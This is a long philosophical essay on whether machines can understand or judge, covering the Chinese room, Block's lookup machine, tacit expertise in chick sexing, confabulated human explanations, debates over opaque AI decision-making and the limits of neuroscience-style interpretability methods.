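In 1984 Searle set out the argument behind the Chinese room. Programs are purely syntactic, that is, they handle symbols only by their form. Minds have semantics, meaning their thoughts are about something. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics, so no program is sufficient for a mind. Searle claims to know what a program is, and to know that nothing of that kind supplies meaning. He is therefore not arguing from ignorance, as he would be if he had only looked for meaning and failed to find it.

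In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle says the Chinese room showed that a program's syntax does not guarantee mental contents. Logic also supports this premise, so not every doubt about the room is a doubt about the premise. Logicians can state rules for a set of symbols without saying what the symbols mean, and must then supply an interpretation separately.

Suppose an electronic device produces a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high voltage stands for "true" and low voltage for "false", the device computes "and". If high stands for "false" and low for "true", the same device computes "or". The way the device operates doesn't determine which of the two it computes.

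This is a good reason to think that a pattern of symbols has no definite meaning by itself, but a weaker reason to think the same of a running computer. Philosophers including Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers point out that a running computer is a physical system in which some states cause others. Chalmers makes the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

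Several theories also hold that meaning depends on causes. In one kind, a state inside a system represents kiwis if it has the right causal connection with the presence of kiwis. If such a theory is correct, a computer connected to the world in the right way could have states that mean something. Searle did not accept these theories, because he thought meaning was closely connected with consciousness.

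Searle could answer Chalmers that a recipe calls for butter, whereas the same program can run on silicon chips or water pipes, so the special properties of any one material are irrelevant to the program. His critics think the pattern of cause and effect that all these machines share is what matters. Neither the Chinese room nor the example from electronics settles this disagreement.

Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, described an odd consequence of Searle's view. Suppose surgeons gradually replaced your neurons with chips that responded to every input just as the neurons had. On that view, you would probably go on speaking exactly as before, but eventually you would stop meaning anything by it. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, discuss a similar claim, that only living tissue can produce consciousness, even if chips could process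 information in the same way. They argue that nobody could test this, because every test of consciousness relies on what people say and do, which the chips would not change. They grant that the claim could still be true. You would insist that nothing had changed whether or not it was true, so your insistence could not refute it.

### Failures of imagination

In Scientific American (1990), Searle wrote that there was a "simple and decisive refutation" of strong AI. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in the same issue with a story about a luminous room. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell had proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine a critic who tests this by waving a magnet in a dark room. The room stays dark, so he concludes that electromagnetic waves are not sufficient for light.

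The waving magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but the critic cannot see them, just as Spallanzani could not hear the calls of his bats. If the hand moves back and forth three times per second, the waves are about 100,000 kilometres long, and people can see only waves shorter than about a thousandth of a millimetre.

The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese, but objected that his argument exploits our ignorance of what understanding and meaning are. Searle replied that light has a causal explanation in physics, while formal symbols have no causal powers, which brings back the dispute about running computers. The comparison with Maxwell also has a limit that favours Searle. The speed Maxwell calculated for his waves matched the speed of light, so his readers had a strong reason not to trust their eyes. Nobody has a comparable theory of how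 running a program would produce understanding.

Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", a story that draws an intuition out of the reader. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he complained that it encourages people to imagine something far too simple. A program that could talk about anything would need vast knowledge of the world, the person it was talking to and the conversation so far. Readers who picture a man with a few slips of paper correctly see that no such arrangement understands Chinese, but then assume that a larger one wouldn't either. Dennett thought philosophers tended to mistake a failure of imagination for an insight into what must be true.

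Dennett also argued that the man in the room would be much too slow to count as intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed, because a system that works very slowly may still be thinking. Dennett's complaint about complexity is better, and it is fair against anyone who relies on how absurd the room looks. But it does not refute Searle's positive premise, because if a pattern of symbols never supplies meaning by itself, a bigger pattern won't either.

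Humans can also be the object of this incredulity. The psychologist Steven Pinker cites a science-fiction story in which aliens discover that human heads are full of meat and cannot believe that humans think. The aliens are in much the same position as Porphyry's crows.

Patricia Churchland argued more generally in a 1996 essay, "The Hornswoggle Problem", that when a problem seems mysterious, this is a fact about us and what we currently know, not a feature of the thing we are studying. People once could not imagine how lifeless molecules could make up living things, and some concluded that life needed an extra ingredient. Biologists later explained growth and heredity without one.

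She is right about what a mystery is, but the history of biology does not show that every mystery ends this way. People could not see how a perpetual motion machine could work either, and no such machine exists. In that case, though, physicists have positive evidence for the conservation of energy, which the machine would violate. Leibniz told Bayle that one must show where a supposed possibility conflicts with reason, and this evidence comes close to doing that.

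Nagel had given a similar warning in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), although he was much less hopeful about explaining the mind. He argued that however much we learn about a bat's body and behaviour, we do not learn what perceiving by echoes is like for the bat. So he thought nobody yet understood how physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states, could be true, but he said it would be a mistake to conclude that it is false. He compared our position to that of a Greek philosopher before Socrates who is told that matter is energy and has no idea how that could be true.

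Nagel added that people can have evidence for something they do not understand. Suppose someone who has never heard of metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. If he knows that the safe has stayed shut, he has reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, though he cannot see how. Without the lock, he would have more reason to suspect that somebody had swapped them. Pfungst's controls, like the lock, could have ruled out an ordinary explanation, but they revealed one for the horse's answers.

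### When a low-level description rules out judgement

People who deny that a system can think often say that it is "just" doing something simpler. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner named this the re-description fallacy in 2024. Klatzmann and Doerig quote their account, in which critics deny a system some mental capacity simply because they can explain its operations in less abstract and more deflating terms. An obvious example is "A brain cannot think, because it is just neurons firing." Klatzmann and Doerig add that one could say humans are "just" the result of selection for passing on genes. The claim that language models just predict words has the same form.

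Such a description may be true, but the critic still has to show that nothing fitting it could have the capacity. Millière and Buckner say that the argument is valid only with evidence of this. Searle did not commit the fallacy, because he argued that manipulating symbols could never be enough for meaning, though his argument may fail.

We can test whether a description rules out a capacity by asking whether it also fits something that has that capacity. "Neurons are firing in her head" is true of a magistrate both when she is weighing a defendant's past and when she is asleep, so we cannot tell from it whether she is judging. But if she got the answer "fifty-six" by remembering that seven eights are fifty-six, we can tell that she did not work it out on this occasion, although she may be able to.

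In a 1981 paper, Ned Block described a machine whose workings do rule out judgement. Suppose a test of conversation lasts an hour. People can type only a limited number of things in that time, so in principle programmers could list every possible conversation in which the machine's side is sensible. When the examiner types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the examiner replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. Block thought the machine would do as well as a person in the test but have no more intelligence than a toaster.

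If the examiner changed a relevant consideration, the machine's answer would change, because the programmers would have written a different entry for that case. The machine would therefore pass the outward test of judgement for the whole hour. But it never weighs anything, because the programmers did all the weighing when they decided which replies were sensible. Only a lookup happens between the question and the answer, so the machine does not judge even by the minimal definition. Varying the questions therefore cannot, as a matter of logic, distinguish a judge from a large enough table.

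In practice nobody could build the table. If a conversation ran to only 100 words, and only ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> possible conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block needed the table only to be logically possible, because he was arguing that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour and not just on the behaviour. If a real system copes with long conversations that nobody could have anticipated, an observer can rule out a complete table on physical grounds, though the system may still combine a smaller one with shortcuts.

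Researchers found such a shortcut in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a test in which BERT had to choose which of two statements was consistent with an argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The two statements were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT did nearly as well as people on the test.

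The researchers then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the questions so that these words no longer helped, BERT did little better than guessing. The claim that BERT was just picking up on certain words could be tested this way because it implied that BERT would fail the altered questions, which a system that followed the arguments should still have been able to answer.

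## Human experts who cannot say how they judge

The man in Searle's room could recite every rule he followed, although he understood no Chinese. Skilled people, by contrast, often understand their work very well but cannot say what rules they follow, or whether they follow any. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell".

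Polanyi observed that people can pick out a friend's face from a thousand others but usually cannot say how. He also gave the example of cycling. A cyclist who begins to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a given lean, the sharpness of the turn she needs is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride.

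Polanyi also held the stronger view that people could never put all of this knowledge into words. He acknowledged that a witness who cannot describe a face can often assemble a likeness from pictures of noses and mouths, but argued that she still cannot say how she matches the pictures to her memory. Even so, the likeness shows that someone who cannot tell us what she knows may just not have been given the means yet.

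### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but a cockerel's comb doesn't appear until he is about a month old. In the 1920s the Japanese discovered how to tell the sexes apart within hours of hatching, and in 1934 schools for chick sexers opened in Washington State and California.

*Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes the work of Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. He held each chick in one hand, squeezed out its droppings and opened its vent to expose a bump the size of a pinhead, which sexers call the bead. He looked at it for about half a second. Five professionals interviewed for the paper said they had needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy and that, at their best, they got 99.4% right at 960 birds an hour. These are their own figures, but hatcheries kept careful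 records because they paid by results. One hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer who was right 97% of the time would have owed it money.

Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* (2002) reports that expert chicken sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. One sexer had heard a colleague say, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel" (Horsey 2002, quoted in The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*).

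Biederman had looked at published pictures of the beads on and off for almost twenty years without finding the difference between male and female. He and Shiffrar asked Carlson to circle the part that mattered in each of 18 pictures, and compared the circled parts. The male beads bulged, while the female ones were flat or hollow. When they showed Carlson sketches of the two shapes, he agreed that this was how to tell the sexes apart.

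The psychologists then tested whether novices could use the rule. They asked 36 students and staff at two universities to sort the 18 pictures, nine of each sex, by intuition. At one university, the novices then spent about a minute reading instructions on where to find the bead and what shapes to look for, and sorted the pictures again in a new order. At the other, they sorted the pictures again without instructions, and their accuracy fell slightly, from 59% to 54%. Because the pictures included many rare and difficult types, the psychologists also estimated how each group would do if every type appeared as often as it does in commercial flocks.

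| Group | Correct on the 18 pictures | Estimate for types in their usual proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Five professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The novices had not, in a minute, become better sexers than the professionals. A professional with a live chick can press the bead and watch how it changes, and most of the five professionals had reservations about working from pictures. All five misjudged one picture in which the angle made a hollow bead look rounded. The novices would also have had to learn to handle the birds.

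The experiment's weaknesses probably make the rule look better than it is. The taught and untaught novices came from different universities, so they were not randomly assigned to the two groups. More importantly, the psychologists worked out the rule from the same 18 pictures that they used in the test, so the novices would probably have done worse on new ones.

Even so, a minute's reading had a large effect on the novices and changed which pictures they got wrong. Before the instruction, novices and professionals mostly had trouble with different pictures (the correlation was 0.21), but afterwards they tended to miss the same ones (0.82). This suggests that the professionals also rely on the shape of the bead, though a misleading picture might fool people using different methods.

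Part of the skill remained unexplained. The professionals said they also recognised particular types of bead and spent years learning the rare ones. One put the number of types at 45 for each sex, and another had heard there were more than a thousand. The stories about sexers exaggerate how little they can say, since some sexers already described male beads as round and female ones as pointy.

Chick sexers were judging long before anyone wrote the instruction sheet. Their answers depended on the bead, and they could check a doubtful bird by cutting it open. If a tray had produced far more females than males, they said they ignored this irrelevant fact and resisted the temptation to call the remaining difficult birds male. In 1950, a test on a hundred birds would have been enough to show that sexers were not guessing, even though they could not say how they judged, because a guesser gets 70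 or more right only about once in 25,000 attempts.

### Reasons that are not causes

Unlike the sexers, who admitted that they could not explain their judgments, people often give a reason for a choice even when they do not know why they made it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that we may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind our choices. In their best-known study, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was of the best quality. The share choosing each pair rose from left to right: 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. If position had no effect, a split that uneven would occur only once or twice in a hundred studies. No shopper gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly all denied it.

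Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer the causes of their choices from general beliefs about what makes people choose things, rather than observing those causes. If so, people will often be right when the real cause is obvious. A man who says he left the building because the fire alarm went off is probably correct, but a stranger could have inferred the same cause.

Critics soon replied that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that people do sometimes know why they acted. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study mistake what introspection is supposed to tell us about. This seems fair, since a shopper may know that one pair felt smoother to her without knowing that its position made it feel smoother.

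The shoppers' denials are also less damning than they seem, because many may have been true. If position had made no difference, about 25% of shoppers would still have chosen the pair on the right. Since 40% chose it, position may have influenced only 15 of every 40 who did.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published a more direct test. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. Three of these times, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the count included those who said later that they had suspected something.

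Most participants therefore explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wore none. The researchers found no clear difference in detail, emotion or confidence between explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs.

The earrings cannot have caused the man's choice, so this experiment avoids the doubt about the stockings. He may still have been describing what he liked about the photograph in his hand, not trying to recall his earlier thoughts. The choices also mattered very little to the participants, and people would presumably notice a swap in a more important choice, such as a house. But if people are about as likely to give a sincere and detailed explanation when it is false as when it is true, the explanation is little evidence of what caused the choice. The same caution applies to machines,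 since a language model has given a mistaken account of how it did addition.

Neither study shows that people fail to judge. The shoppers had no difference in quality to weigh, so their study was a poor test of judgement. The people looking at faces probably did respond to the faces, whatever they said afterwards. The studies do weaken the common assumption that judging means having reasons in mind and being able to report them.

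### When to trust an intuition

If someone's explanation is a poor guide to how she judged, other people need another way to decide whether to trust her. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein approached this problem from opposite sides in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied fire crew commanders and admired their intuition. They usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they saw that it would fail. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each one, and he still felt this after results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

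The two psychologists had expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn those regularities through practice and feedback. They warned that confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Chick sexing meets both conditions very well, because the bead nearly always reveals the sex and trainees practice on live birds that experts then check.

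Neither condition requires anybody to know how the person judges. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers went through particular cases with them in detail and found a range of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital, and the researchers who ran it then created a programme to train new nurses. The explanation allowed nurses to pass the skill on, but the blood tests could already show that the skill was real.

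Feedback can also mislead. The American physician Lewis Thomas described an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was probably giving them the disease, and each new case seemed to confirm his judgement.

In other cases, much of the feedback is missing. A magistrate who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether he would have come back for his trial. She may consider all the right factors and still have little chance to find out whether she weighs them correctly. A computer program trained on records from her court would lack the same information.

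A formula may even apply a person's unstated knowledge more accurately than she does. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used the results of a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg calculated a simple formula that imitated their judgements by giving a fixed weight to each of the test's 11 scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, probably because people can reach different conclusions from the same information on different days, while a formula always gives the same result. Whether such a formula judges depends on how much we require of judging, but we can decide which diagnosis to rely on without settling that question.

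### The parity argument

If someone says a machine cannot judge because nobody can follow how it reaches its answers, an obvious reply is that nobody can follow how a chick sexer's brain does it either. This is the parity argument.

1. Nobody can explain in detail how a human brain reaches a judgement.
2. People judge.
3. So a system can judge even though nobody can explain in detail how it does so.

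The argument is valid and its premises are hard to deny. People can often explain their judgements by giving reasons. A magistrate who says she set a high bail because the defendant had fled before may well be right, and we could test this by showing her similar cases with different histories. But her reason does not explain how her brain gave that history more weight than his job or his family. The sexers show that a person can judge well without being able to give even a reason like hers.

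This version of the argument refutes the general claim that a system can judge only if somebody understands how it does so, much as Porphyry's example of the Scythians refuted the claim that Greeks must be able to understand any rational speaker. It provides no evidence that any particular machine judges, since nobody can follow the tumbling balls in a lottery machine either, and that machine does not judge.

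A critic can accept all this and still treat people and machines differently. Each of us knows from our own case that a human can judge, and other people have brains like ours that develop in much the same way. This gives us a reason to think a stranger can judge, and that reason does not apply to a machine. Philosophers have long objected that this argument from analogy generalises from a single case. The argument may still provide some support, because people resemble each other so closely and in so many details.

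The resemblance affects the observer's starting probability. Suppose she thinks it 90% likely that a human stranger can judge questions of a certain kind and 10% likely that an unfamiliar machine can. She gives both the stronger test from the earlier worked example, which those who can judge pass 80% of the time and those who cannot pass 10% of the time. If both pass, her estimate rises to about 99% for the stranger and 47% for the machine. She can consistently reach different estimates from the same result, and the difference here is not due to opacity.

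However, it is hard to justify starting the estimate for the machine at 10% rather than 3% or 30%. The machine's being unlike us removes one reason to think that it judges, but it is a reason to think that it doesn't only if judging is likely to require features that the machine lacks. The starting point would also matter less as the machine took more tests. If it passed a second, independent test, the estimate would be about 88%.

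A hatchery hires a chick sexer because of her record of sexing chicks accurately. Resemblance to us also cannot explain why we trust experts like her, since the untaught novices had the same kind of brain as the professional sexers but got about 60% of the pictures right.

### Whether machines face a double standard

Another version of the parity argument concerns whether people should rely on an opaque system's judgements. John Zerilli and three colleagues defend it in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). In 2018, a House of Lords committee had said that nobody should deploy an artificial intelligence system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless the system could fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues object that we do not ask this of human judges. A judge gives the reasons she thought mattered, which may not be the ones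 that moved her, and nobody asks for an account of her brain. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overrule a trial judge's impression of whether a witness was honest.

They propose that machines should give explanations of the same kind. For example, an insurer's program could show a driver that she would have qualified for the lowest price if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. They think the amount of explanation we require should usually depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. But they allow that if machines could become far more accurate and less biased than people, it might be right to hold machines to a stricter standard.

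Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues suggest that people may demand less explanation from one another than from machines because they overestimate how well they understand one another (reported by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society). If they are right, the difference in standards partly reflects a mistake about people. Correcting that mistake could lead people to demand either less explanation from machines or more from human judges.

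The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on much that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. Trials showed that patients benefited. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials later showed that the theory was false. London concludes that a general preference for simpler but less accurate diagnostic programs would lead to more deaths.

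London's comparison with aspirin cannot show whether a program can judge, because aspirin does not judge anything, but it is a persuasive argument for relying on programs we don't understand, within limits he sets. He wants regulators to approve each program only for the task it was tested on, and to require trials that measure whether patients do better, because an accurate diagnosis helps nobody if doctors ignore or misuse it.

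London gives the example of a program that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients, which was accurate because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the program to decide who needed intensive care might have sent patients with asthma home. London says that the program's predictions answered a different question from the hospital's. He is right, but a doctor who knew nothing about how the program treated asthma might not have noticed until patients died. So knowing something about how a system works can help people discover which question its output answers.

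Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues that machines should sometimes face a stricter standard than people. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and an automatic system pushed the nose down. We accept explanations from people in terms of beliefs and decisions, and we could likewise say that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. But to prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people choose how to design a machine and can change it much more easily than a brain, so they bear more responsibility for what it does.

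This is a good argument for examining machines closely when we can. Its premise is that engineers can often find out more about a machine than a neuroscientist can about a pilot, not that machines are more opaque than people.

Their other argument concerns networks that nobody can interpret. A network that recognises dogs may rely on a combination of pixel values that we have no word for. They argue that because we then cannot say what its reasons are, we are in no position to regard it as a rational agent or a decision-maker. It may be reasonable to suspend judgement on these grounds, but they also make the stronger claim that explanations in terms of beliefs and reasons do not apply to such a system. The sexer who saw "nothing there" could not name a reason either, yet professional sexers still tell cockerels from pullets. An observer could likewise predict most of the network's answers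 by assuming that it distinguishes dogs from other things, without knowing which pixels it uses.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* gives what seems a better reason for caution. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may be as transparent as people, but says the hidden parts may still differ. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments, so what is hidden in one person's brain is probably much like what is hidden in another's. Opaque machines vary far more and change quickly.

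His point explains why we can learn more from a short test of a person than from the same test of a machine. A driving examiner may watch a learner for 40 minutes on a dry morning and pass her. He has not seen her drive in snow or meet a horse on the road, but he knows that people who drive well in ordinary conditions usually slow down when something strange happens. Nobody knows this about a new driving program that has driven equally well for 40 minutes, so the program needs a longer and more varied test.

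Hill goes too far in suggesting that hidden human processes are safe, given that people have started wars and built nuclear weapons. But he also says that the difference would disappear if there were a single kind of opaque machine that changed slowly and that people had observed for a long time. More observation could therefore answer his objection, which gives no reason to think that a machine cannot judge.

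### Recent replies

Recent work on medicine mostly seeks a middle position. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against letting unexplained programs act on their own, but not against every medical program that lacks an explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* defends explanations that only approximate what a program did, because they can still help doctors use the program accurately and justify their decisions. That would make such explanations much like many human ones. But given the experiment with the faces, we should want evidence that an explanation improves decisions, not just that doctors find it convincing.

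Wood and Rebera (2026), writing mainly about soldiers in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, treat the human inability to state rules as a strength. In their view, an experienced officer of good character sees what a situation requires without applying rules, so she can responsibly use a system she does not fully understand if she knows enough about what it does. They also say that machines only execute processes and cannot decide anything.

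Part of their case is that a program trained to identify enemy soldiers may do so correctly and still miss every reason for holding fire. This is a sound objection to relying on the program alone, because a system cannot weigh something it never receives or has never learned to recognise. The objection depends on what is known about the program, and it could fail for a system with wider information and training.

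Their more general claim is that people can appreciate and respond to situations in ways that nobody can reduce to rules. They argue that if anyone could put these abilities into rules, somebody could have built them into machines, and probably would have. This is another linking premise, and chick sexing is a reason to doubt it. The professionals whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed had worked for an average of 24 years, and none remembered seeing a simple diagram like those on the instruction sheet during training. Even if nobody ever writes down the rules for good military judgement, machines might still be able to have it, because engineers train neural networks on examples without writing rules for them to follow.

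## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

Engineers can train a network without writing its rules, but anyone who wants to know how it works has to search inside it, much as neuroscientists do with brains. If the search finds nothing that looks like judgement, how much that matters depends on how often such searches find what is there. We can't measure this with brains, because nobody has the right answer to check the results against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying neuroscientists' methods to a computer chip that engineers understand completely.

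The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Another team had already removed its casing with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and mapped 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) and their connections accurately enough to simulate the chip running real video games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with nobody playing, and treated the games as the chip's behaviours. They could record every transistor at every moment.

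They also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because engineering students learn one. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the chip). An adder does the addition, and it consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A successful method would have brought someone who did not know this explanation closer to it.

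### What the methods found

Neurologists learn what a part of the brain does partly from what patients lose when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, by holding each in the "on" state, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. It stopped two games in another 200 cases and only one in 186. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors that stopped only one game are not specialized for that game, though a researcher might conclude from these results that some are special Donkey Kong transistors. They belong to adders and other general circuits, which one game presumably needed while starting up and the others did not. The results would have meant more if the chip had been repeating a single operation,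 such as addition, but it is very hard to make a brain do only one thing.

Neuroscientists also measure how a neuron's firing rate varies with some feature of what an animal sees, a relation they call a tuning curve. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a firing, and compared its firing rate with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they illustrate is directly involved in setting it. The pattern probably arose because the stages of the game differed both in brightness and in what the chip was doing.

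They measured correlations among 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Although pairs of transistors were so weakly correlated that they seemed to work independently, a model that assumed independence did badly at predicting how many would switch on together. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in brains and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. In the chip, the pattern revealed nothing about instructions or adders.

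Jonas and Kording then averaged the activity within five regions of the chip and found rhythms that looked much like brain waves but were only by-products of the computation. They also tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another (Granger causality). Some results were correct, such as the influence of the registers on the accumulator, which holds the results of the chip's arithmetic. But in Pitfall the analysis missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

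Dimensionality reduction summarises many measurements with a few underlying patterns. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Two patterns followed the clock that keeps the chip's operations in step, and a third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading memory and writing to it. The method had found real features of the chip. But the researchers could name the patterns only because they already knew what the signals did, and knowing that a chip has a clock does not explain how it adds.

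### What a failed search is worth

A team that knew nothing about computers could have used all these methods, seen nothing that looked like addition, and wrongly concluded that the chip does not add. Much like the visitor to Leibniz's mill, the team would have had every part in view. So if the same methods reveal nothing like judgement in a brain or a neural network, that is weak evidence that there is none.

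We cannot learn from one chip how often the methods would miss such a process, since a method that works half the time would also fail on one chip in two. But the result seems likely to apply more widely, because Jonas and Kording could explain why the methods failed, and the reasons are not specific to chips. For example, removing one part at a time can miss any function that either of two parts can perform alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example, in which components A and B both copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is on. Disabling either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them separately might conclude that neither mattered. She could discover her mistake by switching A on while the input was off, because the output would also turn on.

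Interpretability researchers have met this problem in large networks, where other components can compensate when one is disabled. They also trace "circuits", the parts of a network that seem to produce a particular behaviour, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that these may include only some of the computation involved. A process missing from the traced circuit may therefore still be in the network.

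### Objections and later tests

A chip is not much like a brain. Neurons are noisy and slow, come in hundreds of types, and typically have several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. Brains can also often work around damage, whereas more than half of the chip's transistors were necessary for at least one game. Jonas and Kording accept that these differences are a reason to be careful about generalising, but point out that many of them should make the chip easier to study, because it has one type of transistor, no randomness and relatively few modules.

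This is a good reply about size and noise, but it is weaker on organisation. If neighbouring neurons do similar work, averaging over a region may be more informative in a brain than in a chip, though Jonas and Kording suspect that this apparent order in the brain is partly an illusion. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. If it does not, even a method that succeeded on the chip might fail on the brain.

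Better methods or better hypotheses might also have succeeded. Jonas and Kording did not try every existing method, as Medical Xpress (2017) noted, and they say that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have looked for them. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) had made a similar point with an imaginary neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that those with no picture all have damage to the video card, but she still does not know how a computer works. Brown thought that neuroscientists were discovering plenty of effects but lacked a theory to connect them. If so, researchers' ability to find what they are looking for depends on their ideas as well as their instruments, and we can expect it to improve. That improvement would not make the earlier failures any better as evidence that what they looked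 for is absent.

There have been partial successes. In *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2015), Jonas and Kording had already sorted the transistors around the chip's registers into types, using only their positions and connections. Some of the types matched real roles, such as storing a value or inverting a signal. In *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings* (2019), Arani and Kording studied a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They found that they could meaningfully reverse engineer it by recording enough of its units at once, though considerably fewer than all of them. However, their aim was to approximate how the network's outputs depend on its inputs. The simulator already did this almost perfectly for the chip, without explaining how the chip worked.

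*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) sets a stricter standard in reply to the chip study. A description of a system must predict the smallest changes that would make the system behave in a different way chosen by the researcher. The lesion results fall well short of this standard. They identify transistors that Donkey Kong needs in order to start, but not which ones to alter to make its barrels roll more slowly.

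### Turing's program

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* cites the chip study and asks whether examining the processors is the best way to learn what governs behaviour. One might study what a system does instead, but this can be just as uninformative as looking inside, as Turing (1950) had shown with a much simpler machine in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.

Turing answered the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules tells them what to do in every situation. He said people might lack rules of conduct, such as "stop at red lights", and still obey laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". We look for such laws by observation, and he knew of no circumstances in which anyone could say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws." His opponents needed to assume that if there were laws, we would be able to find them.

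Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, the program returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these results to predict the result for a number they had not tried. Trying all 10<sup>16</sup> possible numbers, at two seconds each, would take over 600 million years.

Turing had been a wartime codebreaker and presumably chose a rule that would be hard to guess, so his program does not show that most rules are hard to find. But one example is enough to refute the premise that observers would always find them. The rule was also short, and someone who could read the program might have understood it quickly. Jonas and Kording had the opposite difficulty with the 6502, because they could see everything inside it and still needed to know what to look for.

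### A dead salmon and random networks

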